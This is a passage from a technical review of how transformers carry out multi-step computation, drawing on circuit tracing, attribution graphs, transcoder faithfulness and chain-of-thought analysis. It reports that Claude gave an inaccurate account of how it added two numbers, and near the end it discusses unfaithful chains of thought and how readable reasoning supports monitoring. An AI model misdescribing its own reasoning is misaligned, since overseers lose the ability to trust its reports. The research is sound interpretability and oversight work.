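In the other task, pairs of letters form the links, and the model has to match letters instead of counting positions. It again repeats one operation, once per hop, and later layers pass the result along unchanged. The researchers predicted from the geometry of the two operations that matching letters would generalize better to longer inputs than counting positions, and it did in both their own models and existing language models. They inferred the operations mainly from attention patterns on correctly solved inputs and from the arrangement of the queries and keys, which is weaker evidence than the scrubbing tests on the tree model.

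### Swaps and assignments

Following a chain of links means finding the next relevant place in the prompt. Tracking a state is different because every item in the prompt is relevant and the order matters. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and the prompt lists four swaps: the first two places, the last two, the first two again, and the last two again. Carrying out the swaps one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB, in four dependent steps.

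We can also combine neighbouring swaps before applying them to the cups. The first two swaps together move the front cup to the back, and so do the last two. Applying this combined move twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB. We can combine all the pairs in parallel, then the pairs of pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Each round needs a table of how two rearrangements combine. Three cups have six possible rearrangements, so the table has 36 entries, but five cups have 120 rearrangements and need 14,400 entries.

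Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that a transformer can use this kind of shortcut to simulate any finite-state machine, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined language models that had learned to follow sequences of swaps, and found two mechanisms. One resembles the pairwise combination above. The other first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then uses pairwise combination to choose among the rest. After four swaps of three cups, for example, the first step leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. As with the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition, accuracy alone can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

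Variable binding, in which a program assigns values to names, also requires following a chain of links. After "a = 7, b = a, c = b", finding the value of c takes three lookups, and other assignments in the program may act as distractions. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked how a transformer learns such a task. According to Urrutia and colleagues' summary, rules of thumb that form early in training persist in the first layers, while a systematic method for tracing variables gradually develops in deeper ones. The trained model therefore uses a mixture of methods, like the tree model.

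### How complete the traces are

Among the models discussed here, researchers have traced the steps layer by layer only in those with one attention head per layer. Circuits are far easier to find in these models. One with six layers has only 20 possible chains of three heads, compared with 380,160 in GPT-2 small. Each model also had to learn only one task.

Under these conditions, tracing gives a nearly complete account of how the model solves part of the tree task. When the goal is at most five edges away, the account describes every step, and swapping activations according to that description barely changes the model's performance. The trace also predicts the distance at which the model begins to depend on its register tokens.

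However, Brinkmann and colleagues could check the mechanism against the weights only in the first two layers. In later layers, heads also influence each other through the MLPs, which made the same analysis intractable. They studied only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the model was trained on shuffled lists. Preliminary observations suggest that the model handles other orders with similar mechanisms but different register tokens. The prompts also use separate tokens for the start and end of an edge, which avoids a complication that ordinary text would present.

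The gaps are largest on long paths, where the answer depends on climbing from the goal, on partial paths from register tokens and on the rule about leaves. The experiments show that all three contribute on average, but not how much each contributes to a particular answer or exactly how the model joins two partial paths. We would need to know both to predict the model's mistakes on long paths.

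## How much multi-step computation has been traced in large models?

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, which allows about 21.5 billion chains of three heads. Earlier circuit studies had used much smaller models, so *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same techniques would work at this size.

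### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

The task was to answer exam questions with four options, labelled A to D. A model has to identify the right option and also produce its letter, and smaller models do poorly at the second part. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla gave the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, but it reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options instead of the letters. The full model gave the right letter 68% of the time. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the full model finds the letter, but not how it identifies the right option.

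They first calculated how much each component directly raises the logit of the right letter above the average of the four. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supply 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. Working backwards from these components, they arrived at the following account:

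1. Content gatherer heads attend from the final position to the text of the right option and bring information about it back. The most important one is about 30% of the way through the layers.
2. Correct letter heads use this information in their queries. They attend to the label of the right option and copy its letter. The strongest is halfway through the layers.
3. Later heads probably amplify the result, but the researchers did not confirm this.

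Causal evidence supports two dependent steps in the account, but the third is a hypothesis. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them and let the rest of the model respond, and the paper has no satisfying explanation for this.

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct letter heads compare. On ordinary questions, they could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. In this space, the keys for the four labels are equally far apart, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each corner might stand for a position in a list, such as "second item", whatever the item's label.

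The three dimensions work less well when the labels are random letters such as O, E, B and P, recovering only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference. The three dimensions therefore represent partly a position in a list and partly the specific letters A to D. Experiments have tested the heads' causal role on ordinary questions, but the description of their features only partly predicts their behaviour on unusual labels.

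### Building an attribution graph

Treating each MLP as one unit hides the thousands of neurons inside it. Ameisen and colleagues instead follow a six-step procedure that builds graphs from features, using a second network that imitates the MLPs.

One method replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder has a similar design but reproduces its own input, so it represents what the model has stored without modelling the MLP's computation. Transcoder features seem no harder to understand than autoencoder features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that 41 of 50 transcoder features were interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an autoencoder.

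Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real output while penalizing active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

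For Claude, the transcoder's average reconstruction error is about 22%, and errors in early layers affect later ones. In a smaller model with 18 layers, replacing the MLPs outright with a transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore calculate the error at every layer and position for the prompt they are studying and add it back. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, but the error terms have no interpretation.

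The researchers fix every head's attention pattern and the normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt, which makes one feature's influence on a later one linear.

**Calculate the edges.** The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them. The edges that enter a feature sum to its input before its threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 1.5 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.8 from a "state" feature and −0.3 from an error term. Its input is 2.0.

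Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the graph is pruned to its most influential nodes. To measure influence, the method ignores the signs of the edge weights and converts the edges entering each node into shares. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 1.5 of the 2.6 entering "Texas", or 58%. If "Texas" in turn has a 40% share of the answer's input, the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has an influence of 0.58 × 0.40, or 23%. A node's total influence on the answer is the sum over all such paths. Pruning typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

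The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes." They then change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

A graph describes one prompt. The transcoder's weights are the same on every prompt, so in principle they could describe a circuit that covers all prompts. But features that never occur together can still have large weights between them, which makes such a circuit hard to read. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give this as the main reason their team turned to studying single prompts.

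### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence in the attribution graph of both a two-step path, which finds the state and then its capital, and a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate features that promote "Austin".

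When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the "Texas" features hardly changed, but Claude's completions were no longer capitals.

In the most specific test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so Claude must be able to work out a capital from its representation of the state. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also worked, but in some cases only when the researchers made the new features much stronger.

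Two dependent steps are therefore causally tested on this prompt. The graph doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the direct association or why the heads attended where they did.

Studies of other models also suggest that the two steps happen in order. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) restored the activations of single components in GPT-2 Large on 100 two-step questions. Attention heads that mainly recovered the intermediate answer tended to be in earlier layers than those that mainly recovered the final answer, though many heads recovered both.

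Zhao and colleagues also used two-step circuits to edit facts in a model. An existing method, ROME, edits a fact in the MLPs where the model seems to store it. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact 61.5% of the time when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5% of questions that required using the fact in a longer chain. Training only the components in the two-step circuit instead gave 49.0% on these longer questions, while training without this restriction gave 25.6%. These results suggest that some parts of the circuit matter for using a fact and not just for recalling it, but they don't identify what each part does.

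Depth can also explain some failures. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Biran and colleagues in which a model computed the intermediate answer too late for the remaining layers to use it. Copying the later representation back into an earlier layer and rerunning the model from there corrected many of the errors. The survey also covers a study that removed questions a model could answer by direct association. Accuracy on the remaining questions was lower by a factor of almost three, so a correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that a model took two steps.

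### Planning a rhyme

In the Dallas example, both steps lead to the next token. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which Claude prepares a word several tokens before writing it. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line that ends in "rabbit". It might have chosen "rabbit" only on reaching the end of the line, but the graph pointed to the line break between the two lines:

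1. Features for the sound of "it" activate features for rhyming with that sound.
2. The rhyme features activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These are active at the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line.
3. At later positions, the "rabbit" features promote words that lead up to the rhyme, such as "like", and finally "rabbit" itself.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude end the line with "habit" instead. Adding a feature for "green", taken from another poem, made Claude restructure the line to end in "green". Changing the features at other positions did not change the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" features produced a line ending in that word 70% of the time.

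This gives three dependent steps with causal tests. The third happens in later forward passes, which use what the model stored at the line break. But features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The transcoder may lack features for the other planned words, or Claude may not always plan.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, published the successes, and say that even those graphs cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the figure doesn't estimate how much of Claude's computation they can explain.

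Their interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer necessarily respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output, such as answering "Sacramento" or ending a line in "green".

A more serious problem for longer procedures is that the replacement model drifts from the original over successive layers. One layer after a change, the two models' responses have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compound, and Ameisen and colleagues found that predictions many layers later were much worse. Each link in a chain might therefore pass a local test even though the graph predicts the effect of the whole chain badly.

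### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing the attention shares leaves the main step of some tasks unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The graph therefore explains less than the two-head induction circuit that researchers found in small models four years earlier.

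Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap by breaking attention scores down into pairs of features. If the residual stream is a sum of feature directions $v_i$, with activations $a_i$ at the query position and $b_j$ at the key position, a head's score before the softmax is

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, v_j$$

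plus terms for biases and errors. Each term measures how much one feature at the query position, paired with one at the key position, increases or decreases attention.

For "Aunt Sally", the breakdown shows the two steps of induction. At "Sally", some heads attend to a title before a name and record that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which leads them to "Sally". Removing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from these heads' keys made Claude predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

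Getting this result required intervening on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention of all the other heads reduced the number needed by more than half, probably because other heads otherwise take over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. So even a two-step procedure can involve many heads in a model of this size.

The method also explains more of a multiple-choice answer. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude picks "B", the label for 1945. Features that mark a correct answer are active on the tokens of that option, and some heads attend to them, especially when the prompt calls for a choice. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them at A or C moved the answer to the option where they were added. Chinchilla's correct letter heads seem to work differently, because they attend to the labels and their queries carry the information about which label is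 right.

Kamath and colleagues can now identify which features drive an attention score, but how much a head attends to a position also depends on the scores of every other position. Their method doesn't automatically identify the features that keep a head from attending elsewhere. There are also many feature pairs to consider. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, a single head has 40,000 pairs.

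Chains of heads are also difficult to trace, because the number of possible routes between two layers grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder at every layer and calculate only the edges between neighbouring layers. Edges through attention then involve only single heads, but edges through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

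### When the imitation takes a shorter route

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs by a different procedure. For example, a network might take four numbers, each either −1 or 1. Its first layer computes whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and its second layer checks whether these two results agree. Because there are only 16 possible combinations of the four numbers, a cross-layer transcoder could have a first-layer feature for each combination, and each feature could write the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder would always be right, but its graph would have one step where the network has two.

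*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of failure in a toy network whose true circuit was known. The transcoders rewrote a deep, multi-hop circuit as a sum of shallow, single-hop ones. The usual penalty for active features can encourage this, since skipping an intermediate result may leave fewer features active. An earlier write-up of the same work adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

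Ameisen and colleagues had seen a related difference between single-layer and cross-layer transcoders when a model completes an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark. The single-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph merges into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read and reduces the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But it also hides that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the single-layer version. If they also do so in the original model, the merged graph is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

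One possible check is to compare the two networks on inputs unlike those in the training data. In the toy example, these could be 0.5 instead of −1 or 1. Georg Lange, who worked on the toy network, agrees that a faithful replacement should pass this test, but argues that passing would not prove it faithful. For example, two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. He also argues that no single-layer transcoder can be faithful to a two-step circuit.

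Another proposal is Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder during training if its output responds to small input changes differently from the output of the layer it imitates. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the example of a number's absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly. If the input 2 occurs very often in training, a transcoder might instead memorise that 2 gives 2. Its output at 2 is then correct, but may not rise by 0.1 when the input rises to 2.1. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists Jacobian matching as a proposed solution to transcoders' reliance on shortcuts or memorised cases.

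Given these results, the number of steps in a cross-layer graph is an unreliable measure of the number of steps in the model. The evidence that Texas is an intermediate step is stronger than the graph alone, because the swap changed the original model's answer. But if the transcoder has merged or skipped a step, researchers have no feature to swap.

### Logic, beliefs and chess moves

Some of the longer cases come from studies that did not use transcoders. Hong and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, gave language models short lists of rules and facts. For example, the rules might include "A or B implies C", the facts might state that A is true and B is false, and the question might ask about C. A short proof should begin with the fact that settles the question, here A. In Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers found four groups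 of heads that together choose this fact:

1. The first group locates the rule that leads to the variable in the question.
2. The second carries information about that rule to the end of the prompt.
3. The third uses it to find the relevant facts.
4. The fourth selects the variable to write.

The four groups form a chain of four dependent steps, and patching experiments support the role assigned to each group. The chain is about as long as the longest one traced in GPT-2 small's name circuit, although this model is roughly 60 times the size of GPT-2 small. Gemma 2 models have similar groups, but the mechanisms are not identical.

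In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They found that the model gives characters, objects and contents labels for their order in the story, such as "first" or "second", and answers using what they call lookbacks. In a lookback, an earlier position stores a label next to some information, a later position holds a copy of the label, and attention matches the two and fetches the information.

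A simple question takes two lookbacks. The first uses the character and the object to find the label of the contents, and the second uses that label to find the word. If the story also states that one character can see the other, a third lookback adds what the observer has learned. Interchange interventions support these intermediate results. As with Alpaca's price comparisons, the evidence mostly concerns what the residual stream represents, so it is less specific about which heads and neurons perform the computation.

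Jenner and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) examined the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network is a transformer with one token position for each square of the board. In puzzles where the best first move depends on the moves that follow, activations on the square of a later move had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on boards where the network found a single best line of play.

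The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But the researchers did not trace how it finds that move, so the part of the procedure most like a search, where the next position to examine depends on earlier results, remains unexplained. The evidence also doesn't show that the network compares many possible continuations, as a conventional chess program does.

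### Do harder questions use more layers?

If a model computes each step from the result of the previous one, questions with more steps should need more layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short family stories. A two-hop story might say that Ana has a son called Luis and that Luis has a sister named Eva. The model then has to complete "Therefore, Eva is Ana's". Other stories have up to ten hops. The answer is always one token, so the model has to find it in a single forward pass.

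The researchers tested models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to read a provisional answer from every layer. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of the number of hops. In several of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

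A second test measured when information moves between positions. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, for example from brother to father, and then restored the original residual stream at one layer and position. If the original answer returns, the relevant information is still at that position or has already arrived there. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer, and the models used more layers to combine it with the rest.

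The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Hu and colleagues (2025) had earlier found no systematic relation between difficulty and depth, though they used less controlled tasks and averaged their measures over many tokens. The logit lens can also mislead. One version of Phi-4 reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where its top prediction was often a fill-in-the-blank line. Neither test identifies the intermediate relations the model computes, so the study shows where the computation happens but not what its steps are.

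The pattern was clearer after further training on 1,000 of these stories. When Curth and colleagues adjusted all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the answers to harder stories emerged at later layers, and the models combined relations as they appeared, before reaching the question. When the researchers made only small adjustments to the attention weights, answers emerged at similar layers regardless of story length, although the models still used more layers to move information in longer stories.

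Both kinds of training worked on new stories of up to ten hops. On stories with 11 to 15 hops, the models with small adjustments kept their accuracy, while the fully retrained ones did worse. Curth and colleagues suggest that the retrained models had learned to use their full depth for the lengths they were trained on, which left no layers for further steps. But the longer stories cover only three generations, so they contain more siblings, which may allow shortcuts. "My brother's brother" is usually another brother, and a model that skips such links needs fewer steps than there are hops.

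## What changes when a model writes its steps out?

Curth and colleagues used family stories in which the model had to fit up to ten hops into one forward pass. If the model is allowed to first write that Eva is Ana's daughter, it can use that result to work out how Eva's son is related to Ana. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and it changes how many dependent steps a model can take.

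### How a written token adds depth

A layer can read only what lower layers wrote, even at earlier positions. So if a result first appears in the last layer, later passes can use it only through the token the model outputs. The next pass starts with that token's embedding at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. A token carries little information, less than 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, but a model can write as many tokens as it needs.

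Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much sequential computation fits between two points where a person could read the intermediate result. They count an operation on one or two numbers as depth 1, and operations that run in parallel count only once. Adding four numbers takes depth 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time. Take a small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output:

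1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 2.
2. The second multiplies, adds four products and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 4.
3. The output multiplies and adds four products, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, while a third hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13.

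Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's 26-layer, 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 4,490 for the longest text it accepts. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the bound is 11,662.

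These figures don't count steps of reasoning. A typical layer of the 1-billion-parameter version accounts for 169 of the 4,490, much of it sums and normalisation. The measure is more useful for comparing designs:

| Design | What opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | Layers, and slowly with the length of the text |
| Recurrent network | Layers plus tokens |
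| Transformer that reads back a vector instead of a token | Layers times the number of vectors |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No fixed limit |

If the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reasons for 1,000 passes and writes a token after each one, its opaque depth is at most 4,490. If it instead passes on a vector that nobody can read, the upper bound rises to about 4.5 million. The computation is equally long in both cases, but only writing tokens leaves a readable result after every pass. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that pass on vectors, using modular arithmetic tasks in which the experimenter knows every intermediate state.

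The comparison depends on tokens being readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect tokens to be readable because models learn to use words by imitating human text, but they warn that much more training only for correct answers could make them less so. One test is to paraphrase the written steps. If performance drops, the model may have relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

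### Accuracy without the chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask how well a transformer can do without the content of its chain. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can reach on it as the inputs get longer. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times is such a circuit, whatever its training. Three results follow:

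- Replacing a finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it brings accuracy down to the ceiling or below.
- No computation of fixed depth can closely imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. If the model beats it by 0.4, the imitation's distribution of chains must differ from the model's by at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Once the chain is complete, a circuit of fixed depth can read the answer from it, because the model itself does so in one pass.

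None of this requires the chain to make sense to a person.

Their main test resembles the shuffled cups. An even number of swaps can put five objects into 60 different arrangements, and the model has to combine a long sequence of such rearrangements. For long sequences, the ceiling on accuracy is that of guessing, 1/60 or about 0.017. He and colleagues take this ceiling from a result by Miles and Viola. Limits of this kind generally rest on conjectures that complexity theorists believe but haven't proved.

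Four-layer transformers that wrote out the running result after every rearrangement solved sequences of every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019. Without written steps, models with two, four and eight layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements. That is far more than one per layer, but less than if each added layer doubled the number, since going from four layers to eight would then multiply it by 16.

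Some failures in these experiments have causes other than depth. Models that wrote only some of the running results never did better than guessing, even though a four-layer model can track about 30 rearrangements in one pass. When the gaps between written results are short, training is a more likely cause than depth. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, got 62% of four-step sequences right with its full chain and at most 3% without it. But it did equally badly without a chain on two easier versions of the task, whose ceiling is 1, so its failure without a chain is weak evidence for the ceiling.

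The ceiling on mathematical benchmarks is unknown, but the chain of thought has a large effect. Replacing it with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Pan and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, which often require long sequences of dependent steps.

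Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but their order may still have mattered when the model wrote them. By the end, the model may only need to find the sentence that states the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen's chains on the AIME, the model answered 33% of the problems correctly, and that half already contained the answer for 38%.

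### One circuit for every written step

A model runs through its layers again for each token it writes, so it can reuse one small circuit for every step. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) found such a circuit in transformers with two layers and one head per layer. One of their tasks is parity, in which a state starts at 0 and flips whenever the input is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the model writes the states 1, 1, 0, 1.

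Leave out the opening token that names the task, and number the inputs 1 to 4. An end marker is then at position 5, and the first two states are at positions 6 and 7. To write the third state, the model does the following at position 7:

1. The first head attends to the end marker and fetches its position, 5.
2. The first MLP calculates which input comes next, $7 - 5 + 1 = 3$.
3. The second head attends to position 3 and copies the input there, 1.
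4. The second MLP combines this input with the current state, also 1, and produces 0.

The next pass repeats the procedure one position later. Only the last step depends on the rule for updating the state. To check this, Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy its input, then retrained only the second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy. Restricting both heads to the attention pattern described here kept accuracy perfect, but blocking either head from attending to its main target lowered accuracy almost to chance.

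Other circuits can perform the same task. Position subtraction was difficult in narrower models, where some second heads attended only to every other input, probably because the first layer had already stored each input's predecessor beside it. A one-layer model also learned to write correct parity chains.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, analyse a procedure with two stages. Their task is the path-finding problem that Brinkmann and colleagues gave a six-layer model, but their transformer has one layer with two heads and no MLP. It first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it. With the edges 1→5, 5→2 and 2→9, root 1 and goal 9, it writes:

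| Step | Pair of nodes, from the first head | Stage, from the second head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 2 | Up |
| 2 | 2, 5 | Up |
| 3 | 5, 1 | Up |
| 4 | 1, 5 | Down |
| 5 | 5, 2 | Down |
| 6 | 2, 9 | Down |

On the way up, the first head finds the edge that ends at the current node and writes it in reverse. On the way down, it does the same with the pairs it wrote earlier. The second head normally copies the current stage. At the root, it attends instead to the prompt's root marker, which is labeled "down", and this label triggers the change of direction. A path of $m$ edges takes $2m$ passes, so the length of path the model can handle no longer depends on the number of layers.

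Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution and that it works on new trees. The proof assumes perpendicular vectors for the nodes and fixes some of the weights in advance. The training examples also include the correct stage at every step, and the model reads back its whole output vector instead of a single token. The proof therefore applies to a simplified transformer and doesn't establish how language models learn to reason.

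### Circuits during chain of thought in pretrained models

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of Llama-2 7B as it reasons about invented categories. In a typical problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model must determine whether Max is bright. It writes out each step before it answers. The invented words prevent the model from recalling the answer and should reduce the role of the MLPs.

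Dutta and colleagues divided the text into ten subtasks of three types: deciding what to write next, copying a statement and drawing an inference. The sets of heads for the three types overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected them to differ. The heads they had selected for inference worked on all ten subtasks. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep more than 90% of its accuracy, a much larger share than the 26 of 144 in GPT-2 small's name circuit.

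Heads that write the answer to a subtask appear only from about the middle layers onwards. Several heads write the same answer in parallel, taking it from different places in the text. For example, after "Max is a", the model can take "tumpus" from the question or from the sentence it has just written. Heads drew on the model's own text mostly when making inferences and the decisions just before them. So even when a model writes out an intermediate result, its next step may not depend on that statement alone.

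This account describes the routes but doesn't test them separately. Dutta and colleagues traced them through attention patterns and the tokens that each head's output promotes, and left them all active because removing one might cause others to compensate.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies an attribution graph to one word in a longer chain. The model wrote "Wait" after about 1,100 tokens of work on a competition problem, just after it had found the correct answer. The largest contributions to that word came from features that promote backtracking words, which explains little about why the model wrote it at that point. The graph also leaves out the computation that the reasoning model shares with the model it was trained from.

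*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) includes a graph for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, in which the written reasoning contributed very little to the chosen token. Most of the contribution came from internal biases, especially the marker at the start of the text. This is a single case, but it shows why written reasoning can't be assumed to explain an answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) proposes looking for mismatches between the written reasoning and the model's internal computation by tracing selected tokens and combining the results into a graph for each sentence.

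### Measuring the effect of a sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes chains of thought sentence by sentence, because tracing every token of a long chain would be impractical. The study used 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

Their main method compares what happens with and without a sentence. The model continues 100 times from just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it, where it may write something else. The researchers discard continuations from before the sentence that begin with a similar one. If $p$ is the distribution of final answers with the sentence and $p'$ the distribution with a different one, the sentence's importance is the KL divergence

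$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p)$$

A simpler test interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. Calculations change the forced answer most, while plans and expressions of doubt have more effect when the model is free to continue. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits, so the answer is 19. A decision to check the first digit could determine the final answer, even if the forced answer changes only after the later calculation.

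Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. This should isolate the sentence's direct effects, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. The two measures agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The measures are meant to capture partly different things, and resampling is noisy, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is error.

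Resampling also takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a typical solution would require about 30 million tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by estimating how parts of one fixed chain affect the probability of later parts. The number of forward passes then grows only in proportion to the number of parts. Both approaches can identify a sentence that matters, but neither shows how the model computed or used it.

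### Simpler passes, longer explanations

Writing steps out can make each forward pass easier to explain, because each pass only has to advance the procedure a little. But the explanation then also has to show how the passes depend on one another. A solution of 4,208 tokens has about 8.9 million pairs in which a later pass could depend on an earlier token. Grouping the tokens into 144 sentences reduces this to about 10,300 pairs. An iteration head avoids the problem because the same description applies to every pass, but nobody has shown that the chains of large reasoning models are that regular.

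The written steps don't show all of the model's computation either, because a token records only the result of a step. For example, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its attribution graph. A model can therefore need its chain of thought to reach the answer even though the chain omits or misdescribes part of the computation.

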